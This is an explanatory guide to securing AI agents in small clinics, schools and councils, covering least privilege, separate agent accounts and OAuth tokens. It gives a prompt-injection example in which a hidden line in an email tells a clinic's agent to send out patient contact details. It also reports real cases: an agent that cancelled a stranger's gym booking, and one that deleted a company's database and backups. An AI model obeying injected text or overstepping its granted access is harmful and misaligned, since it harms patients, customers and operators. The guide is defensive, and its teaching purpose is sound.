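# Securing AI agents in small organisations such as clinics, schools and local governments

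## What an AI agent is and why small organisations find it hard to secure

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending an email or changing a record. A chatbot, by contrast, only gives its user text to act on. Clinics, schools and local governments often have more office work than people to do it, which makes agents attractive to them. Many also have no security staff, hold records that could hurt people if leaked, and depend on outside firms to keep their computers running.

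The example is an invented clinic with 25 staff, 12,000 patient records and an IT contractor who works four hours a week. Its agent answers about 80 appointment emails a day. It reads each message, checks the calendar, books, moves or cancels the appointment, and replies.

### From an incoming email to a changed appointment

A patient emails on Monday morning to ask whether she can move Thursday's appointment to next week, and the email's arrival starts the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* calls such a starting condition a trigger. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

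The software around the model first assembles a text from the agent's standing instructions (answer appointment requests, offer only free slots, pass anything medical to the front desk), then the patient's email, then anything the agent has saved from earlier exchanges, such as that she prefers mornings. The model reads all of this as one continuous text and, on its own, can only produce more text. It becomes part of an agent because the software treats output in a fixed format as a command to use a tool. Here, the first command is to look up the sender's bookings.

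The tool is ordinary program code that talks to the calendar. The calendar only accepts authorised programs, so the tool presents a credential, usually an access token, which is a digital key that lets one program act in another without anyone typing a password. The tool returns "Thursday, 10:20", and the software adds this to the text and runs the model again. The model's next outputs are requests to look up next week's free slots, then to move the booking, then to send a reply. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the action and updates the record of what has happened so far. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

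An agent's credentials limit what it can do, even when its instructions are narrower. Suppose the clinic tells its agent to access only appointments but gives it a token that also opens the clinical notes. The agent can then open the notes, and the only safeguard is an instruction that the model will probably follow.

### Operator, supplier and managed service provider

The clinic is the operator, the organisation that uses an agent in its own systems. The supplier is the firm that sells or hosts the agent, and it may rent the model from a large AI company that the clinic never deals with. A managed service provider (MSP) is an outside firm that runs IT for many clients, mostly remotely. The clinic's contractor does an MSP's work on a small scale.

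Security depends on who controls each part of the agent. Dehghantanha treats the model as a black box that an attacker can manipulate, and describes operators as controlling the layer around it, which consists of the tool definitions, the closed environments in which tools run, the documents the agent may fetch, and the policies. That description fits an organisation with its own engineers, but a clinic that rents a finished product controls much less. It decides which accounts to connect, writes some of the instructions, and can otherwise change only the settings the supplier makes available.

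Many small organisations rely on an outside IT firm for their security. The education annex to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 77% of primary schools use an external provider to manage their cyber security, compared with 54% of secondary schools. Some of the primary schools interviewed had no resources to run AI security tools themselves and hoped that their provider might be using some on their behalf.

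### How an ordinary email becomes an attack

In the next email to the clinic, the sender also asks to move an appointment. Further down, perhaps in white letters on a white background, the sender has added an instruction for the assistant to send tomorrow's full appointment list, with phone numbers, to a certain address. A receptionist would not do it, but the model has only a single run of text, which contains both the clinic's instructions and the sender's.

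Prompt injection is text placed in a message, document or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) traces the weakness to the same ability that makes language models useful, which is following instructions written in plain language. The models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. In both attacks, trusted and untrusted material arrive through the same channel.

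He also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. The distinction matters to a clinic because a jailbroken chatbot mostly embarrasses its supplier, while an injected agent harms the clinic and its patients. A manager who has heard only of jailbreaking may conclude that such attacks are not the clinic's concern. Official advice for small firms can leave the same impression. *Artificial intelligence for small business*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with New Zealand's cyber security centre and an Australian small business council, defines prompt injection as malicious instructions in user inputs, and gives the example of a hacker who tricks a chatbot. That definition is right for chatbots, the guide's subject, but too narrow for an agent that reads email, because an attacker who knows the clinic's email address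 can send the agent instructions without using the clinic's software.

How much damage follows depends on what else the agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of untrusted input, access to private data and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, because the attacker then can't reach the agent, has no private data to steal, or can't get the data out. Email is one way to send data out, but a tool that loads an image from a web address, or offers a person a link to click, can also carry information to whoever owns the address.

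The clinic's agent has all three parts of the trifecta because its job requires it to read mail from anyone, see who is coming to which doctor and when, and write back. Willison advises people who combine tools for themselves to avoid the combination entirely. The clinic cannot fully follow this advice, since an agent that answers appointment emails must both read them and reply, but the clinic can still choose how much private data the agent can access.

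The trifecta is also a test only for data theft. An injected instruction could make an agent cancel all of a clinic's Thursday appointments even if the agent had no way to send data out.

Willison lists more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. He reports that the suppliers promptly fixed almost all of these faults, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. But a supplier can block only the routes in its own product. If the clinic connects one firm's mail tool to another firm's records system, neither firm has tested the combination.

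Least privilege, an older principle, limits the damage by giving an account only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that breaks this principle because it can see everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. In the clinic, least privilege means the agent can see appointment times and contact details but can't open the clinical notes. The hidden line in the email may still work. If it does, it will expose names and phone numbers, which is bad, but not 12,000 medical histories.

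### What small operators have to work with

Someone has to set up that narrow access and review it whenever the supplier adds a feature, and in the clinic that person is the contractor. Eighty emails a day is about 400 in a five-day week. If the contractor spent all four of their weekly hours reading the agent's replies, they would have 36 seconds for each and no time for backups, updates or the printer.

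The best figures on staffing come from schools. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of school technology leaders by their American association, drew 607 responses between January and March 2026. Some 65% of respondents said they lacked the staff they needed for cyber security. In districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils, 78% had between one and three full-time IT posts to cover everything from classroom laptops to the payroll system. Just over half of all respondents named insufficient staff skills as a barrier. A quarter had never heard the term "agentic AI", and only 36% could explain it. Head teachers and office managers are unlikely to do better, since the respondents are the people in charge of school technology.

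Money is also a problem. The same share of CoSN's respondents, 65%, had no dedicated cyber security budget. The Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* reports that 68% of American state and local bodies lack the budget for their major security priorities. Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*, which covers the same research, adds that many spend less than $100,000 a year on security and that most cannot borrow or make large emergency investments. These figures include states as well as villages, so the smallest bodies are probably worse off than average.

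These bodies have also lost some free support. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center is a shared service that passes threat warnings and defensive tools to American state and local governments. Federal money kept membership free for more than twenty years, but the funding stopped in 2025 and the centre began to charge fees. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026), membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. Of the 1,592 members with the smallest budgets, 254 have free or discounted membership.

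Shared administrator logins are harder to count. In the invented clinic, the practice manager and the contractor share a login called "admin", which came with the records system years ago. If the agent uses it too, nobody can later tell from the logs who changed a booking. The nearest figure from DSIT is that 98% of primary schools restrict administrator rights to specific users, but that could include schools where those users share one login.

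The evidence on inherited systems is clearer. Only 45% of primary schools in the DSIT annex had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, though almost all had firewalls and malware protection. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an education business that discovered a breach in April 2024 affecting tens of thousands of students, parents and staff. The attacker had used a weakness for which a fix already existed but had not been installed. The exposed system held welfare requests and medical certificates.

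An organisation with few staff can still hold a lot of data, and that data can leak without an attacker. In another case from the same guide, a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded names, contact details and health records from a government programme into an AI system in early 2025, causing a notifiable data breach. Guidance for small organisations has started to appear, but it can fit them poorly. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), is meant to be usable by smaller bodies without AI security specialists, yet its main intended readers are chief information officers, security chiefs and senior managers.

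### How many already use agents

Nobody seems to know how many small organisations use AI agents. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 cover AI in general, which includes a teacher using it to draft a worksheet, a camera that recognises number plates and an agent with access to the mailbox.

CoSN's results show how much the wording matters. In 2026, 64% of American school districts used AI in their operations, up from 37% a year earlier, but the most common uses were cameras and tools that monitor student safety. Among current AI projects, 54% of districts were giving administrative staff office suites with built-in AI, such as Gemini or Copilot, and 7% were preparing their identity and access management, the systems that decide which accounts can open what. These office suites include email and file storage. If districts later switch on agents inside them, most will do so with access rights that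 nobody has revised for agents.

DSIT found that 53% of both primary and secondary schools in Britain had adopted some AI tools by late 2025, compared with 21% of businesses. Among primary schools using or considering AI, 56% have some practice for managing its security risks, compared with 24% of businesses using it or actively considering it. The school samples were small (273 primaries and 222 secondaries, with margins of error of about six percentage points), and the department says the annex reporting the school figures should not count as official statistics. The official figures, in DSIT's main survey, cover businesses and charities, including the finding that 44% of micro businesses have an external cyber security provider. The differences between schools and businesses make business figures a poor substitute for data on schools or parish councils, although writers on small organisations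 often have little else.

Evidence on AI use in local government is scarcest for the smallest bodies. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) surveyed English councils between December 2024 and February 2025 and found that 91% of those responding already used AI or were exploring it. But English councils are mostly large employers, and *AI in local government* (2026), a review of British practice, found that many still considered themselves to be at an early stage. In Pennsylvania, nearly 90% of the 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed staff in such municipalities and received 35 responses, from a self-selected group that it does not present as a national sample. Two-thirds of respondents used generative AI at work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used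 personal, free accounts for work tasks. Most had no policy on generative AI, and half named lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use. They mainly used it for writing, summarising and taking meeting notes, which a chatbot can do. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, but agents may arrive the same way, through individual staff before the organisation has made any decision about them.

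Medical surveys cover doctors or practices of every size rather than small clinics alone. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of American physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The use most like the invented clinic's is much less common. In the full results (American Medical Association, 2026), 19% of physicians had AI draft replies to patients' portal messages, up from 9% in 2024, and a person still has to send each draft.

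The Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), whose members run American medical practices, polls them on single questions. Harrop (2026) reports that AI played some part in patient visits at 83% of the 189 groups that answered in August. Front offices are changing more slowly. In June, MGMA (2026) found that 26% of 260 groups had redesigned a role or adjusted staffing with the help of AI in the past year, mostly in scheduling, registration, billing and routine correspondence. In MGMA's February poll (2026) of 177 practices, scheduling was the most common answer, at 31%, to where they were looking to AI and automation to improve patients' access. A clinic might therefore realistically want an agent that handles appointment emails, though no survey shows how many clinics of 25 people already have one.

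## Deciding which tasks to give an agent and where to run it

Before the clinic chooses a task for an agent, it should find out which agents its staff already use. A receptionist may have connected a personal assistant to the shared mailbox, or an update may have added an agent to the office suite.

### Listing the agents already in use

Surveys of owners will miss many of the AI tools their staff use, because owners can only report the ones they know about. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* reports that 43% of small and medium Australian firms had adopted some AI by early 2026, with agents still largely unused. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG study in which 48% of Australian employees who use AI admitted to breaching company policy with it.

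Consumer products make this easier. In November 2026, three Singapore government agencies issued advice on personal agents after Meta launched one there that connects to Gmail and Google Calendar. The agencies recommended that people ask their employer before connecting a work account and keep agents out of healthcare accounts altogether, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*. To follow the first recommendation, the clinic's staff need to know whom to ask.

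The list can be a spreadsheet with one row for each agent. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a guide for small firms with little technical expertise, recommends recording each agent's purpose, its main users, the systems and data it can reach, and any outside data libraries it uses. The National AI Centre's *AI register template* (2026), from the Australian government, adds the people accountable for each system and covers AI features inside common software, which are easy to forget because nobody bought them separately. The contractor can fill in part of the list from the office suite's administration page, which usually shows the outside programs staff have given access to their accounts. Asking staff at a meeting, and promising that nobody will get into trouble, will probably turn up more.

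Each row also needs the names of the people responsible for the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In the clinic, the practice manager and the contractor will share most of these jobs. The contractor is away for most of the week, so someone at the front desk must also know how to switch the agent off.

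### Describing and testing a task

The clinic should then write down what starts the proposed agent, what it reads, what it can change, who receives its output and what it must never access. NCSC-IE asks Irish public bodies for a similar record, which includes a named owner and the data the agent must not access.

Half a page is enough, and the clinic may find while writing it that it does not need an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* covers interim advice from August 2026, in which the UK's NCSC tells firms to first assess how much autonomy a system needs. An online booking page could replace many of the clinic's 80 daily emails, and ordinary booking software does not follow instructions that a stranger types into it.

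If the clinic still wants an agent, it can use the lethal trifecta to assess the risk of data theft, and assess the risk of other damage by asking whether it could undo what the agent does.

A case from an Australian gym shows why it is necessary to check separately whether an agent's actions can be undone. A man had installed the open-source agent OpenClaw himself, and he asked it whether he could move up from fourth place on a class waiting list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. He asked it to undo the change, but it could not, and the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back. The gym's website showed members the booking limits, but the booking system did not enforce them or check whether people were cancelling their own places. The Australian Signals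 Directorate's notice on the incident (2026) gave it as an example of an agent reaching its goal in a way its user had not approved. The agent belonged to a customer, not the gym, so the clinic should also expect patients' agents to try its booking system.

Backups make an action reversible only if the agent cannot reach them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, advice from a British accountancy body, recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives so that an agent cannot reach them.

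After these tests, the clinic can accept the task, narrow it or refuse it. Narrowing it means taking an ability away from the agent, for example by removing a permission, not just adding a line to its instructions. The Straits Times reports that the Singapore agencies warn users against relying on chat instructions alone and tell them to set limits in the app's settings.

### The clinic's agent in three versions

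The most limited agent the clinic could choose reads incoming mail and the free slots in the calendar, then drafts a reply for a receptionist to send. Anyone can still email it a malicious instruction, but it has no way to send data out, provided that it cannot browse the web and that drafts do not load images automatically. The receptionist can delete a bad draft. The clinic can accept this version, although checking 80 drafts at 45 seconds each takes an hour a day, so it saves typing but not reading.

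The next version also books, moves and cancels appointments and sends its own replies, so it now has all three parts of the trifecta. The clinic can restore a cancelled booking if the calendar keeps a history and somebody notices in time, but another patient may already have taken the slot, or the original patient may have stayed at home.

This version needs tighter limits. The booking tool could show the agent only free slots and the sender's own appointments, and allow one change per message. Front-desk staff could handle cancellations. Ordinary code, instead of the model, could fill in a standard confirmation message and send it only to the address on the patient's file. An attacker who forged a patient's address might still move that patient's appointment, but the real patient would get the confirmation and could complain.

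The Cyber Readiness Institute and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man give small organisations stricter advice, listing sending emails among the actions that need a person's approval. If this were followed literally, a receptionist would have to approve all 80 replies. A fixed confirmation seems a reasonable exception, because the model chooses neither the words nor the recipient. A person should still approve any reply that the model writes itself.

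In the broadest version, the agent also reads patient records so that it can answer questions such as whether to eat before a blood test. One successful injection could then expose 12,000 medical histories, and the clinic could not undo the leak. The clinic should refuse this version because appointments do not require the records and the front desk already handles medical questions.

| Version | Private data within reach | Way to send data out | Can the clinic undo a mistake? | Decision |
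|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies only | Incoming mail and free slots | No, staff send each reply | Yes, by deleting the draft | Accept |
| Also books and replies | Names, contact details and appointments | Yes | Partly, if somebody notices in time | Narrow |
| Also reads patient records | 12,000 medical histories | Yes | No, once a record has left | Refuse |

### The joint guidance of May 2026

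Official advice is more cautious than this test. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start with clearly defined ones, and prioritise the ability to reverse and contain failures over efficiency.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups, each with an invented scenario:

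- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, as when an attacker takes over a procurement agent's broad permissions through a minor tool.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor setup. A customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who controls its third-party scheduling component can go on using them and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
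- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its operator did not intend. An agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs, because somebody outside the IT team added that to a request and its permissions allowed it.
- Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another. A planning fault overloads the system, one agent's invented output becomes another's fact, and an agent under strain picks a malicious tool.
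- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace a decision. Several agents handle a payment together, and the scattered logs do not show which one caused an error.

A clinic with one agent faces little risk from agents misleading each other. Its most likely problems are that the agent has too much access, is set up carelessly or behaves unexpectedly. A scheduling add-on would expose the clinic to much the same fault as the support agent.

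The agencies name government, critical infrastructure and industry as the audience for their guidance, so it was not written mainly for clinics. On its website, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) labels the guidance as content for large organisations, infrastructure and government. The directorate's notice about the gym was also addressed to small and medium businesses, but it is a page long. Its *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) is written for small businesses, but covers attackers who use AI, not how to run an agent.

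An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, including strong authentication, an encrypted and closed environment for the system, credentials that expire when a job ends, an analysis of likely attacks, and a response plan that people regularly test. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes these as "relatively mature" practices, and they go well beyond a baseline standard such as the UK's Cyber Essentials. The appendix has only two headings, design and development, and most of the items under them are work for whoever builds the agent. The clinic could not begin if it had to do them all itself.

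### Who can carry out the recommendations

The main text is harder to divide by audience. The agencies wrote the advice on design and development mainly for firms that build and sell agents, but they wrote the advice on deployment and operation for both suppliers and operators. The clinic has to work out which of those recommendations it can follow.

The guidance is long, but a contractor with four hours a week can still write the task description with explicit prohibitions, remove access that the task does not need, and have the agent write drafts before allowing it to make bookings. The contractor and the practice manager can also decide together which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want people, not the agent, to make that decision. The list of agents needs an occasional check against the programs actually connected. Most of this work falls in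 the first few weeks, followed by short reviews.

Only the supplier can build in the technical protections, which include a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, filters for malicious instructions, a fresh permission check at every action, logs of each tool the agent uses and a way to return to an earlier version. It is also the supplier's job to train the agent against attacks and hire people to try to break it. The clinic can ask about all of this before it buys. The Cyber Readiness Institute suggests asking whether the agent has its own login or uses the customer's, whether the customer can require approval for particular actions, and what happens to the data when the contract ends. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also suggests asking how fast the supplier fixes security faults and what it logs.

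The Cyber Readiness Institute also recommends choosing a supplier with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines whether the supplier's security controls worked over a period of time. The report is useful evidence about how the supplier handles data, but it does not show that the supplier's agent can resist an instruction hidden in an email.

Neither the clinic nor its supplier can follow some of the recommendations. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions, to run several independent monitoring systems, and to have agents check one another's output. The clinic lacks the staff time and money for this, and a supplier cannot independently monitor its own product. In the appendix, the agencies also tell owners to include only components they fully understand, although the same guidance describes agents' decisions as opaque.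 The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current testing methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, so a supplier that promises the clinic a proven safe agent is promising too much.

DIGIT quotes a test from the UK's shorter version of the guidance, under which an agent is not ready if its operator cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. The clinic will understand little of how the model works and can monitor only a sample of the agent's actions, but it can contain them well, mainly by choosing a narrow task.

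### When nearly all the data is sensitive

The agencies' advice to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to apply in a clinic or a school. An appointment list shows who is seeing which doctor. School records include children's addresses, absences and welfare concerns, and a council's inbox contains complaints about neighbours and requests for help with debts. If all of this counts as sensitive, the advice rules out even the drafts-only agent, because patients describe their symptoms in emails about appointments. The clinic could still use an agent to order gloves, draft a newsletter or answer questions about opening hours, but these tasks are a small part of its work.

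The agencies define neither "low-risk" nor "non-sensitive", and other parts of the guidance fit a looser reading. Just before that advice, they warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data", which would be unnecessary if agents could have no sensitive data at all. They also want a person to approve the deletion of critical records, which an agent limited to trivial work would never handle. On this reading, narrow access with human approval might be acceptable, but the agencies never say so. The strict sentence also remains in the Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September.

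The drafts-only agent is easier to justify under either reading. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that, in the UK NCSC's advice on agents for cyber defence, the lowest-risk actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. The centre's chief technology officer for architecture added that research is still needed to prove such actions are low-risk. A clinic that lets its agent book appointments is making its own judgement about risk and should record its reasons.

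Ireland's guidelines for public bodies, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, give more practical detail but do not address the hard case. They set out seven principles across five stages, from design to retirement, mostly as questions for the organisation to answer. The guidelines are advisory, and NCSC-IE expects even small bodies to read them alongside a separate risk assessment, a general security framework, and government guidance on responsible AI and data protection.

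In one of its two worked scenarios, a department of about 500 staff, 20 times the size of the clinic, introduces an AI assistant that a supplier runs and staff open in a browser. The assistant cannot reach mailboxes, calendars or shared files, and staff may not give it personal data or case files. They must also check the full contents of a document for hidden instructions before uploading it. An agent that answers email removes that protection because it reads each message before anyone else does.

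In the other scenario, a large department builds a chatbot for the public and a version for its own caseworkers. Both answer questions and point people to the right process, but neither decides anything or has access to live case files. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean that neither system is an agent that acts on people's records, so a school that wants an agent to answer parents has no example to follow.

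### Whether splitting tasks solves the problem

One reply to this objection is to split the task so that the agent handles only the harmless part. This works completely for some office work. A school can have an agent write the wording of a letter about poor attendance, then add the names and figures with an ordinary mail merge, so the agent never receives a pupil's record. In its small-business guide, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends removing or anonymising personal details before using an AI tool, and the school loses nothing by doing so here.

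Appointment emails are harder to split, because the agent has to identify whose appointment to move. The clinic could limit the model to reading each email and filling in a short form with the type of request and the preferred days. Ordinary code would match the sender to a booking, find a slot and send the confirmation. Only that code would have access to the calendar, and it would not interpret the untrusted text of the email. An emailed instruction to send out tomorrow's appointment list would fail, since the form has no field for it.

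The split greatly reduces what a thief could take, but the task remains sensitive. Whatever patients write about their health still passes through the model and the computer system of the supplier that runs it. The model may also misread a message and move an appointment that the patient wanted to keep.

The agents also have to stay separate in everyday use. If two agents pass each other free text instead of a fixed form, that text can include a malicious instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem, the "confused deputy", in which somebody with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to act for them. A later update or a helpful colleague may also reconnect the agents, for instance by giving the one that reads email access to the calendar so that it can answer more questions.

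Splitting work between separate agents also costs money. According to NCSC-IE, the Irish department keeps its public and internal chatbots apart, with separate data for each, but it has a dedicated engineering team and a specialist contractor. The clinic's contractor could not build and maintain the form-based agent in four hours a week, so the clinic would have to find a supplier that already sells one.

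Other tasks cannot be split because the agent has to combine the parts to be useful. An agent that summarises a patient's history for a specialist must read the history, which may itself include untrusted text such as letters from other hospitals. An agent that answers a parent's email about a child's support plan needs both the email and the plan. Splitting therefore brings much scheduling and routine correspondence within the official advice, but not work that depends on reading someone's file.

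### Where to run the agent

The clinic can rent an agent that a supplier hosts, switch on one built into its office suite, or install one on its own computer. The choice changes who does the security work.

| | Who configures it | Who updates it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-hosted agent | The supplier sets most of it; the clinic chooses accounts, permissions and approvals | The supplier | The supplier for faults in its product, as far as the contract goes; the clinic for the task and access it chose |
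| Agent in an office suite | The suite's maker sets the features; the clinic decides who may use them and which files each person can open | The suite's maker, which may add features | The maker under its standard terms; the clinic for its users and file permissions |
| Self-hosted agent | The clinic or its contractor | The clinic or its contractor | The clinic, for almost everything |

A supplier-hosted agent that does one job suits the clinic best, because it can come with narrow permissions and needs little maintenance. However, it makes the clinic dependent on the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate warns small businesses that a weakness in a supplier's systems or models can affect them too. A supplier can also change the product after the clinic has tested it. In the Irish browser scenario, NCSC-IE has the department check every month that its opt-out from model training is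 still active, in case an update has reset it. The clinic's contractor could do the same in a few minutes.

An office-suite agent is the easiest to start, since the clinic already pays for the suite and has accounts in it. But the agent usually has the same access as the person using it, so if everyone in the clinic can open an old folder of scanned referral letters, the agent can too. Before switching it on, the contractor would have to correct file permissions that may have built up over years. If the suite offers no way to limit the agent to appointment mail, the clinic should leave it off.

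Self-hosting can keep patient data on the clinic's own equipment, but only if the model runs there too. The gym customer installed OpenClaw himself, but it ran on Claude, a model from an outside company, Anthropic. Self-hosting is also the most work. In the Irish chatbot scenario, the department hosts its own model and must track security notices for the model, the software that runs it and every component they depend on. It also tests updates before installing them and pays for a yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. For the clinic, self-hosting makes sense only if an MSP takes over this work under contract.

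The organisation still makes the decision under any of these arrangements. The UK's NCSC wants a person to be accountable for deploying an agent and for the access it receives, according to DIGIT. Legal responsibility may be less clear. IBTimes UK notes that the Australian computer offences closest to the gym case require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and the man in that case had only asked for a place in a class.

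The clinic can at least assign practical duties in advance. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) advises organisations to make clear which firm is responsible for each part of an AI system, so they know whom to call when something goes wrong. For the clinic, that means writing down who fixes the agent, who fixes the calendar connection, and who answers the phone when the contractor is not working.

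## Giving the agent its own account and limited access

Wherever the clinic's agent runs, it needs access to the mailbox and the calendar. The quickest way is for the practice manager to connect it under her own login, which takes a minute but lets the agent open everything she can. The contractor can instead set up an agent account, a separate login that only one agent uses. This takes longer, but it lets the clinic decide what the agent can reach.

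### Borrowed rights and the agent's own rights

Microsoft describes both arrangements in its developer documentation. An agent working on a user's behalf receives a token with that user's permissions and acts as that user. An agent with its own identity signs in with its own credentials, has its own permissions and can send mail from its own mailbox.

If the clinic's agent used the practice manager's login, it could open payroll and staff files as well as the calendar. The logs might show her name against bookings she hadn't handled. If she took over the clinic's finances, the agent would gain access to the financial records too, without anybody deciding that it should. If she left and the contractor closed her login, the agent would stop working.

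Letting an agent use a staff member's access rights suits some tasks. When a doctor asks it to find a document, it can't show her a file that she couldn't open herself, while an agent with its own broad account could. But the clinic's agent starts work when a stranger sends an email, and no staff member's rights match a stranger's request.

An agent with a separate account can still have far too much access. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can let a program read mail under its own identity, and unless the administrator narrows that permission, it covers every mailbox in the organisation. Microsoft blocks agent accounts from holding certain high-risk permissions, but the contractor still has to limit the account's access to what the task requires.

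### What happens when someone clicks "allow"

Staff usually connect an agent through a permission screen. The agent's software sends the user to a page run by the mail provider. The page names the software and lists the permissions it is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. When the user clicks "allow", the provider records the user's consent. In Microsoft's design for agents, the software collects its tokens in a separate step after the click.

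The supplier typically gets an access token that works for about an hour, and a refresh token that it can use to get new access tokens for weeks or months without asking the user again. It never receives the user's password, and changing that password may not end its access. The supplier also stores the tokens on its own computers, so anyone who breaks into those computers may be able to use the tokens.

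According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites, had signed up for Context.ai's consumer AI office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but its settings appear to have let the employee grant this access. An intruder at Context.ai probably stole some users' access tokens, then apparently used one in 2026 to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds its mail and files. Trend Micro reports that the attack exposed stored settings from a limited number of Vercel customers' projects.

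The contractor can prevent this by requiring an administrator to approve every outside app. In Google Workspace, the API Controls page lists the apps that already have access and those awaiting approval, according to Securonix's account of the Vercel breach. Microsoft has gone further with its own agent accounts. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that these accounts cannot open a permission screen, so an administrator must authorise their permissions in advance.

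### Setting up the account

The contractor starts by creating a separate login for the agent, such as "appointments-agent", in each system it uses, instead of giving it the shared "admin" login. Each agent needs its own login and its own keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share between agents or protect poorly. Agents with separate accounts may still share credentials. In Microsoft's design, agent accounts belong to a parent called a blueprint, which holds the credentials they sign in with. Compass Security (2026) points out that an attacker who obtains the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent under it. This matters little to a clinic with one agent, but a group of schools with a dozen agents under one blueprint could lose control of them all.

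The new account should start with no access, and the contractor should then add specific folders and functions. The clinic's agent needs one mail folder, into which a rule moves appointment requests, and the next two weeks of the calendar. If the supplier can offer two functions, "find a free slot" and "move this booking", the agent does not need general control of the calendar. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for laboratory instruments. It recommends giving an agent a single function for taking an image, instead of separate controls for motors, shutters and detectors, and having the tool enforce the safety limits because the agent cannot be relied on to do so.

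The contractor should then sign in as the agent and try to open a clinical note, because a token may allow more than its label suggests. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token created only to manage web domains. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task, and the hosting company's system gave every such token blanket permissions. PocketOS could not have restricted those permissions, but a test would have revealed them.

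Reading and writing should have separate permissions, and preferably separate tokens. The part of the software that reads email and looks up free slots can use a read-only token, while only the booking function holds the token that can change the calendar. Someone who steals the read-only token can see appointments but cannot cancel them. If the calendar has separate permissions for changing and deleting entries, the agent needs only permission to change them. The agent should never have an administrator account, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to be unable to change their own privileges.

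The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job ends, and fresh ones for each high-impact action. The contractor can't issue a new token for each of 80 emails a day, so the supplier has to automate this. The clinic can set the whole connection to expire regularly, perhaps every 90 days, after which somebody must renew it. It should expire on a day when the contractor is working, or the agent will stop with nobody there to restart it.

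The clinic's list of agents already names the people responsible, and the contractor can add each account's permissions and end date. Microsoft's agent product includes recorded ownership, which Microsoft calls sponsorship. In the clinic, the owner would be the practice manager, who knows whether the agent is still useful, while the contractor handles the settings. *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), by Okta, which sells login systems, reports that attackers using stolen passwords often get in through accounts left over from former staff or old software, and that these accounts frequently have no clear owner.

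When a trial ends or the clinic changes supplier, the contractor should revoke the tokens in the mail and calendar systems, delete the agent's login, and ask the supplier to delete its copies. Removing the app from a screen or cancelling the subscription may leave the tokens working.

### The confused deputy

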